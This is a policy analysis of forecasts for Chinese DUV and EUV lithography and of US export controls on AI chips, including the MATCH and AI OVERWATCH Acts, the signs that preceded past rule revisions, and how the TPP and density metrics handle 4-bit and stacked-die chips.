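The most explicit public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with the newsletter The Substrate. It estimates in two ways when Chinese lithography machines will support large-scale commercial production, at 7 nm for immersion DUV and 5 nm for EUV.

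One way to estimate China's timeline is to add the time the whole industry took to the year China started. Companies formed a consortium to develop EUV in 1997, and TSMC used EUV for 5 nm production in 2020, 23 years later. If China started in earnest in 2015, with its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan, it would reach that point in 2038. If it started in 2021, it would get there in 2044.

The other way to estimate the date is to match China's best machine to an old ASML one and add the time it took to get from that machine to 5 nm production. Low and colleagues consider the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 or 2008, which came 14 or 12 years before TSMC's 5 nm production. Counting from 2025, that gives 2037 to 2039.

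| Large-scale production with Chinese machines | Industry history | Comparable ASML machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These estimates are starting points that Low and colleagues expect other evidence to shift, and they are sensitive to small differences in judgement. The Financial Times compared China's best immersion scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, while Low and colleagues placed it two years earlier in ASML's development. Accepting the newspaper's comparison would bring their 2033–2036 range forward to 2031–2034. The EUV comparison may instead make the projected dates too early, since ASML shipped its 2006 tools to outside research centres, whereas the Shenzhen machine had not exposed a wafer.

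China has several advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that tin droplets work and that ASML's early experiments with xenon did not. It has hired ASML engineers, hacked the company several times and can take apart the DUV machines it owns. The state will pay for research that no supplier would fund commercially. AI systems can already write much of the software and may speed up simulation and experiments. Low and colleagues consider the effect of AI one of the largest uncertainties. The number of years it might save is hard to estimate because engineers still have to polish mirrors and expose wafers to find out what fails.

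However, China's suppliers are much weaker than ASML's were, and its chipmakers are less able to help. ASML improved its machines by running them at TSMC, whose engineers could tell whether a bad wafer was the scanner's fault. SMIC would find that harder because its yields are already low. Nobody has a good way to weigh these disadvantages against China's advantages, but predicting large-scale EUV production in the 2020s would require much stronger evidence than a light source and a prototype.

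### Chinese DUV machines

Domestic DUV machines are closer. In July 2026 Reuters named the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the maker of the first Chinese immersion scanners to go into production. Aishengna absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with Huawei, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's older scanner maker. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing on production lines.

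The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Neither the company nor its customers have published its speed or overlay accuracy, which determine whether multi-patterning works at an acceptable yield. Many critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production to five machines. Tom's Hardware notes that a future export control could cut off those parts.

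ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, and Chinese fabs already have at least 340 DUV machines, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need 17 years to build 340. But 20 scanners could matter a lot for AI chips if they worked well. If each ran at a third of the 330 wafers an hour of ASML's fastest models, for 70 per cent of the time, and each advanced wafer needed 40 immersion passes, together they could process about 28,000 wafers a month. That is close to the Wall Street Journal's figure for China's total advanced output in 2025. Everything in that calculation except ASML's speed is an assumption, and the scanners would first have to hold overlay tight enough for 7 nm.

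SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It announced a 28 nm-capable immersion scanner in 2023 and has never deployed one. According to Global Times, SMEE said in November 2026 that its dry DUV machines, an older type without the water film, had processed more than 10 million wafers on customers' production lines and were available 92 per cent of the time. At 100 wafers an hour, that is about 12 machine-years, or a handful of scanners running for a few years. It would still be progress for a company whose machines Chinese fabs had mostly used for packaging.

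The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years but considers Chinese EUV machines unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS places China about where ASML stood in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV systems. At ASML's pace, China would mass-produce them in about 2041.

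### Foreign machines and the MATCH Act

Until domestic scanners are good enough, SMIC depends on ASML. Chinese fabs that are allowed to import the NXT:1980Di can still buy it under Dutch licences, and they need parts, software updates and engineers for the machines they have. Multi-patterning makes this support more important, because it puts each wafer through the scanner more often and small errors accumulate as the machine wears, as VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* (2026) explains. Some Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to maintain and upgrade older ASML machines.

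The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close much of this route. It would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, and control servicing. The US government would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. It would have 150 days after enactment, extendable by up to 90, to secure matching controls, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. If negotiations failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to the foreign machines directly.

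Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still has to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. Negotiators softened the Senate's original text, which had a policy of denying licences to repair and update restricted machines. Companies would now need American permission but would not face an outright ban. The effect of this change will depend on how often the government grants permission.

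If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension. Chinese firms used earlier grace periods to stock up on tools and memory, and would have a strong reason to do it again. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to make sure the bill did not pass.

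### Do controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in that conclusion because it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the argument is plausible. A new scanner improves only when a fab runs it on real wafers, and Chinese fabs had little reason to accept a worse machine while they could buy ASML's. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a domestic scanner. SMIC began testing one after the controls tightened.

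Chinese fabs bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Lost sales would leave ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts with less money for research. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, told the Hindustan Times that a ban on servicing would probably let Aishengna take over ASML's installed machines, and that it could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the scanners and study their data. The softer wording on servicing reduces that risk if the government grants enough permissions.

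Supporters of controls can reply that China was going to build these tools anyway. The state founded SMEE's programme in 2002, long before the restrictions in this history. Since the end of 2025, the government has also required new fab capacity to use at least half domestic equipment, which creates customers for Chinese toolmakers. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology institute, told Global Times that domestic substitution would continue "whether the US tightens or eases" its controls. He was warning Washington, but if he is right, easing the controls would not slow Chinese toolmaking either.

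Lithography also fits the acceleration argument badly. Washington and its allies have restricted lithography equipment longest, yet only 18 per cent of China's purchases of it were domestic in 2025, against over 40 per cent for etching and deposition. Technical difficulty seems to matter more than the incentive that restrictions create.

A ban on DUV sales would limit SMIC's expansion within months, while the extra effort it provoked in China would produce good scanners years later. The case for the controls is therefore stronger if the next few years of AI development matter most, and weaker if the main concern is China's position in the late 2030s. This argument hardly applies to EUV, because China has been unable to buy those machines since 2019 and the MATCH Act would not change its reasons for building one. The bill's broadest harm would be outside AI, because China uses the same DUV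 machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

### First chip, commercial yield and volume

The published dates conflict much less once they are sorted by what they describe.

| Event | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | Chinese government's target | 2028 |
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | People close to the project | 2030 |
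| Commercial EUV light source | Langdao Silex | 2029–2031 |
| "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | By 2030 |
| EUV machines | UBS | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV | Low and colleagues | 2037–2044 |
| High-volume output of immersion DUV machines | UBS | 2028–2031 |
| Large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese DUV | Low and colleagues | 2032–2038 |

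A first chip proves only that a process can work once, because the team can choose the best die from hundreds of wafers, take days over each exposure and ignore the cost. ASML had machines at roughly this stage from 2006, but commercial production with EUV began 13 years later, in 2019. China could meet its 2028 target and still be a decade from using EUV for ordinary production.

A process has a commercial yield when enough chips on each wafer work for the maker to sell them at a price someone will pay. In China, subsidies may lower the yield required. A 5 nm process with the 33 per cent yield in the older SMIC forecast could make phone chips for Huawei and still be useless for large AI dies, because defects ruin a much higher share of those. The release of a 5 nm phone would therefore be weak evidence of when a 5 nm accelerator will follow.

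Volume depends on yield and on how many scanners, wafers and memory stacks a country has. SMIC was making 7 nm-class mining chips in 2021, using imported machines that already worked, yet by the Journal's figures China's advanced output was still only about 30,000 wafers a month four years later. With EUV, China would start from nothing. Low and colleagues think it might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while ASML's early customers bought only tens.

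Tom's Hardware suggests watching for three events, each at a different stage. An exposed wafer from the Shenzhen prototype would bring a first EUV chip within reach. Production wafers from an Aishengna scanner, with published speed and yield, would be evidence of commercial use. Delivery of close to 20 scanners in 2027 would be the first sign of volume, and it is the only one of the three events that could noticeably increase China's supply of AI chips before 2030.

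## Signs that another revision is coming

A new Huawei chip or a working Chinese scanner changes the US export limits only if officials or lawmakers act on it, and how they act determines how much warning outsiders get.

### How a limit changes

BIS writes most of the rules. It normally clears a draft with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and an office within the White House budget office then reviews it. Part of this work is public. The government regularly publishes the Unified Agenda, a list of the rules each agency is preparing, and the budget office posts a draft's title when it receives the draft.

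Records of rules sent to OMB for review give little indication of what the rules will change. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks these submissions, reported in *BIS Sends Semiconductor Final Rule to OMB* (2023) that BIS had submitted a rule on advanced chips on 27 November 2023. That rule probably became the April 2024 corrections, which changed no numerical thresholds. In June 2026 BIS submitted a rule titled "Critical Technologies Controls". According to the same blog's *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), its agenda entry mentioned only controls on emerging technologies, so it was unclear whether the rule would affect AI chips.

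Most American agencies must publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from this. BIS usually issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect on publication or soon afterwards, and collects comments later. BIS (2023) extended the comment period for the October 2023 rules to 17 January 2024, two months after the rules took effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association's comment on the foundry rule, *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), is dated 14 March 2025, six weeks after foundries had to start applying the rule. In January 2026 BIS issued a final rule without first issuing an interim one.

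The November 2026 rule came about differently because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that, the week before BIS released the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that Commerce was slow to restrict companies such as Megaspeed, but said Commerce "has the pen". Predicting the next rule now requires following the Treasury as well as Commerce.

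The government can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, without issuing a rule. The public learned of the April 2025 letter on the H20 only when Nvidia disclosed it to investors six days later. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can likewise tell a supplier that particular chips might end up in a restricted data centre, and the supplier then needs a licence, according to the National Law Review. Such a requirement could begin without anyone outside the companies knowing.

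Congress can write limits into law that BIS cannot relax on its own. Bills are public from the start, but congressional leaders often settle their final contents in private.

### What was visible before four revisions

Each lead time below ends on one of four dates: 17 October 2023, when BIS announced the density limits; 9 April 2025, when the H20 restriction began; 15 January 2026, when the H200 rule took effect; or 15 November 2026, when BIS announced the limit on rented computing.

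| Revision | Public sign | Lead time | Did it point the right way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Nvidia released the A800, just under the link limit | 11 months | Yes |
| | Unified Agenda entry for a rule answering comments on the 2022 controls | Several months | Yes, but without details |
| | The Wall Street Journal reported plans for tighter AI chip limits | 16 weeks | Yes |
| April 2025 | Nvidia prepared the H20, just under the 2023 limits | 17 months | Yes |
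| | Commerce Secretary Raimondo warned against redesigned chips | 16 months | Yes, but far too early |
| | Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing limits on the H20 | 10 weeks | Yes |
| | The press reported that the plan had been dropped | Days | No |
| January 2026 | Senators proposed the GAIN AI Act | 4½ months | No |
| | Trump and Xi agreed a truce | 11 weeks | Yes |
| | Bessent suggested selling China older chips | 10 weeks | Yes, but he named a different chip |
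| | Trump announced H200 sales | 5 weeks | Yes |
| November 2026 | BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule | 18 months | Yes, but without a date |
| | BIS told data-centre operators they could continue their ongoing activity | 5½ months | No |
| | The New York Times reported on Alice Huang and Megaspeed | 17 days | Yes |
| | The White House added remote-access limits to a bill | At least 4 days | Yes |
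| | The Information reported that a rule was nearly ready | At least 3 days | Yes |

The earliest useful sign of another revision was a chip designed to fall just under a limit. The government eventually restricted the two most important examples, the A800 and the H20. Nvidia also designed the RTX 4090 D and the RTX Pro 6000D to fall just under a limit, but no later revision singled out either card. Neither was as useful to Chinese companies as the A800 or the H20, because the RTX 4090 D was a gaming card and the RTX Pro 6000D had about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. How close a chip is to the limit therefore matters less than how many Chinese AI developers buy it and whether they can use it for work the limit was meant to restrict.

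Raimondo's warning shows how poorly such signs predict timing. At a defence forum in December 2023, she told chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold to let China do AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 remained legal to sell for another 16 months. Cronicaweb's *Los legisladores presionan a la administración de Biden para imponer restricciones* reports that she also complained at the forum that BIS had the same budget as ten years earlier and twice as many licence applications. That complaint was a better guide than her warning to how fast BIS would move.

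Trade talks were a reliable sign of the two relaxations in 2025 (the return of the H20 in July and Trump's H200 announcement in December). They were a poor guide in 2026, when Trump met Xi in September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but BIS announced the remote-access rule four days before the second meeting.

Scandal probably influenced the timing of that rule more than diplomacy did. Surging chip imports in Southeast Asia had been visible for years, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months on the case before it passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. No rule followed until the Times reported on 29 October 2026 that American intelligence considered Alice Huang a Chinese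 asset. An enforcement case therefore becomes a strong sign of revision only once it is in the news and politicians have to answer for it.

Leaks about a coming revision appear late but are usually right. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published by 12 November, described the rule accurately and suggested that Commerce wanted it to help answer its critics. The main exception is the April 2025 report that the H20 was safe from new controls, which was costly for anyone who relied on it.

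The GAIN AI Act was the clearest false sign of tighter limits. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 2 September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025), and the Senate passed it. Nvidia and the White House then lobbied successfully to remove it, and the next change loosened the limits. The press also overestimated how far the limits would loosen. In November 2025 it still expected Nvidia to launch the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips for China, but the January 2026 rule loosened the limits only enough to allow chips already on sale.

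The table makes all these signs look better at predicting revisions than they are, because it covers only revisions that happened. Warnings that were not followed by a revision are harder to find afterwards, and four revisions are too few to estimate any sign's success rate reliably.

### Signs to follow in 2027

| Sign | Date or level | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Congress votes on the defence act | December 2026 | Tighter |
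| Industry comments on the November rule | Due by 19 January 2027 | Looser |
| Licences for data centres already above 12 million TPP | Needed by 17 February 2027 | Looser if BIS grants most of them |
| New records of chip approvals for China | Total above about 900,000 | Tighter, through Congress |
| Huawei's chips pass the 21,000 TPP ceiling | Planned for mid-2027 | Looser |
| American chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic | As makers release them | New definition, probably looser |
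| American chips with stacked dies | As makers release them | New definition, probably tighter |
| Trump and Xi bargain over trade | At their next meeting | Looser, or a delay in tightening |

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The bill that would change the limits most is the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, over the objections of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a companion bill in April. Lawmakers have revised the text since then, so the final version may differ from the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which divides data-centre chips into two groups:

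| Measure | "Covered" chips | "Restricted" chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| TPP with density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 or more | No limit |
| Links (GB/s) | 1,100 or more | No limit |
| Memory and links together (GB/s) | 1,700 or more | No limit |
| Chips first sold after 1 January 2026 | Same limits as above | The TPP and density limits for "covered" chips |

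Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers the same three bandwidth figures in April 2025. The bill would therefore put into public law limits that BIS has never published.

BIS would have to refuse every licence for a restricted chip. For a covered chip such as the H200, it would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Lawmakers borrowed the procedure from the law on arms sales. They have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law and never stopped a sale, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). The notice requirement would mainly delay chip sales and publicise them.

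Khawam argues that the measure in the last row of the table would stop companies from designing future chips to fit under the limits. That is largely true for training chips. But a new chip with the H20's specifications, a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, would not trigger any of the TPP and density limits. Its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s would make it a covered chip, and BIS could still license it after notifying Congress.

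Other parts of the bill would have faster effects. It would cancel all existing licences for covered chips, including the approvals for about 880,000 chips that a House committee disclosed in November. BIS would have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the government gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. The limits would stay fixed for 24 months after the strategy was delivered. After that, BIS could change them only after consulting Congress and winning a majority vote of the agencies that review export licences.

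On 3 December 2026 congressional leaders finalised an agreement to put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the defence act, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring stocks. Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would now block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban on the most advanced chips and on remote access to them.

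The bills have better prospects than the GAIN AI Act had. The White House added the remote-access provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and the bills have survived the private negotiations in which the GAIN AI Act was dropped. The defence act still has to pass, and lawmakers are arguing over unrelated parts of it. Twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If the act failed, the Democrats could bring the chip bills back after they take control of both chambers in January. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supports the bills.

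### What the administration has signalled

Bessent gave the clearest statement of the administration's intentions on 20 November 2026, when he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had now curtailed remote access, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. He meant that sales of older chips such as the H200 needed no further limits. He said he did not expect the policy to change, even though Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

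This is worth taking seriously because his November 2025 remarks came a month before Trump allowed the H200. The interview is good evidence that the administration does not plan to lower the H200 ceiling on its own, but much weaker evidence about Congress or about action against individual companies. Three days after the interview, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

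### Licence records and comments

The January rule caps shipments of each chip to China at half of its American sales. In March, Khawam estimated the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. BIS had approved 879,868 by May, according to the licence records released by the House committee, which end on 11 May 2026. If that estimate is right, approvals had almost reached the cap, although deliveries remained far below it. Approvals well beyond 900,000 would mean that American customers had bought many more of these chips or that BIS was reading the cap loosely.

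Congress could learn which. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee can publish licence data, and Democrats take control of the committee in January. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban H200 sales to China.

Pentagon listings may also signal a coming revision. In February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, then withdrew the listing and restored it in June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. BIS approved chips for the companies between the two listings. The February listing was an early sign of the criticism that followed in November.

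Comments on the November rule are more likely to loosen it than to tighten it, because the companies that bear the costs write most of them. Comments have had some effect before. BIS presented the October 2023 rule partly as a response to comments on the 2022 rule, although it still tightened the limits. The April 2024 corrections came 11 weeks after comments closed on the 2023 rules. At the same pace, BIS would amend the November rule in early April 2027. BIS is most likely to change how the rule adds up linked data centres and whether it counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, since lawyers already disagree about how to read the text.

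Existing data centres face an earlier deadline of 17 February. If BIS grants most of the licences they need, the 12 million TPP limit will work more like a reporting requirement than a barrier. Refusals would show that BIS means to cut the computing power available to Chinese companies abroad.

### Chips that the measures misjudge

New chip designs could force BIS to rewrite its definitions even if it wanted to keep the same thresholds. TPP uses whichever precision gives the highest score. Suppose two chips each perform 1,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 10,000. If one of them can also perform 4-bit operations at four times that rate, its TPP rises to 5,000 × 4, or 20,000. The two chips would train a model equally fast at 8 bits, but one would have twice the other's TPP and be just under the January ceiling of 21,000.

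This result is possible because the silicon needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, while TPP grows only in proportion to that length. As more chips get fast 4-bit modes, a fixed TPP limit will therefore allow less training performance. Chipmakers will have grounds to ask for a higher limit or a separate one for each precision. A designer could also leave out the fast 4-bit mode to lower a training chip's TPP.

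The precision used to calculate TPP also affects when Chinese chips appear to pass the American ceiling. Huawei's Ascend 960PR, due in mid-2027, would be the first to do so, but its TPP of 32,000 is based on 4-bit arithmetic. American chipmakers could then argue that the ceiling stops them from selling chips slower than Huawei's.

Stacking dies distorts density in the opposite direction, by lowering it. BIS divides TPP by an area that includes advanced logic dies beneath other dies. Half of Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 18,000, below the 21,000 ceiling. On a die the size of the H100's, its density would be 22, enough to make it a restricted chip under the Senate bill. If Nvidia stacked that die on a second one of the same size that held cache memory and input/output circuits, the density would fall to 11, provided BIS counted the lower die as logic. The chip would be no slower and would take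 up no more space on the circuit board.

The bill's clause on new chips would still catch that design, because its TPP is over 4,800. Smaller stacked chips could benefit more. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, in the top tier of the 2023 rule. Stacking it on a second die of equal size would lower the density to 3.3, a range in which that rule required only notification. BIS could prevent this by calculating density from the area the stack covers, as it already does for HBM.

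### Fixed limits or moving ones

The 4,800 limit has stayed the same since 2022. It was set just below the TPP of the A100, a leading chip of 2020, and is now about 9 per cent of the B300's. A fixed limit is easy to follow because a seller needs only a data sheet, but it gradually becomes outdated as American and Chinese chips improve. Huawei's Ascend 950, with a TPP of 8,000, is already well over the level at which an American chip needs a licence.

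In July 2025, after the government allowed H20 sales to China again, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed tying the limit to Chinese technology. He argued that officials should have compared the H20 with the best chip China could make at scale, not with Nvidia's best chips, and that the limit should stay just ahead of what China could make, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Under his proposal, American companies could compete with Huawei without selling China a chip much better than it could make for itself.

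This standard is hard to apply because it depends on what "at scale" means. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, so officials could disagree for months over whether a new Ascend qualified. The limit would also rise as China's chips improved. In 2026 it would have been near the 950's TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's. If Huawei delivered the 960PR on schedule and in volume, the limit would pass 32,000 in 2027. That is well above the present ceiling, so a proposal that was strict in 2025 could become looser than current policy.

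A more basic objection is that China has too few chips overall, as well as too few good ones. Moolenaar himself contrasted 200,000 Huawei processors in 2025 with the 14 million that American companies planned to deploy. With such a shortage, even an imported chip no better than a domestic one adds to China's computing power. A limit of this kind would also need a cap on quantity, which Moolenaar proposed the following month.

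Bessent instead suggested tying the limit to the most advanced American chips. In November 2025 he called Blackwell the "crown jewel" and suggested that Nvidia could sell it to China once it was two, three or four steps behind the company's best, perhaps in 12 or 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. Launch dates are public, so regulators could apply this standard without estimating Chinese output. Chipmakers could also plan for sales of older chips.

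The size of the lead depends on how fast chips improve. At the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip one year behind the frontier has 62 per cent of its TPP, and a chip two years behind has about 38 per cent. Memory bandwidth grows more slowly, so the chip two years behind would have about 66 per cent of the frontier chip's bandwidth. A lag would therefore protect the American lead in training much better than the lead in inference. It would also let China buy better chips every year, whether or not its own chips improved.

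Counting in months or in chip generations also gives different dates for when China could buy Blackwell. A year after Bessent's remark, the earlier of his two dates had arrived, and Nvidia was selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. The H200 is two generations behind Vera Rubin, and by that count Blackwell would qualify only when Nvidia launched Vera Rubin's successor. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell out of China.

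The Senate bill sets fixed numerical limits that can be revised only after a delay. If the government delivered the required strategy in early 2027, the 21,000 limit would hold until early 2029, by which time Huawei plans to be selling the Ascend 970. BIS could then be enforcing a limit that Chinese chips had passed long before. That would matter less if Huawei could make only small numbers of them.

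Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, rejects all these standards and would ban all AI chip exports to China. Khawam quotes his view that no policy on such exports can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". A ban would end the argument over how good an exported chip may be, but BIS would still need a numerical threshold to separate AI chips from the processors in phones, laptops and gaming cards.
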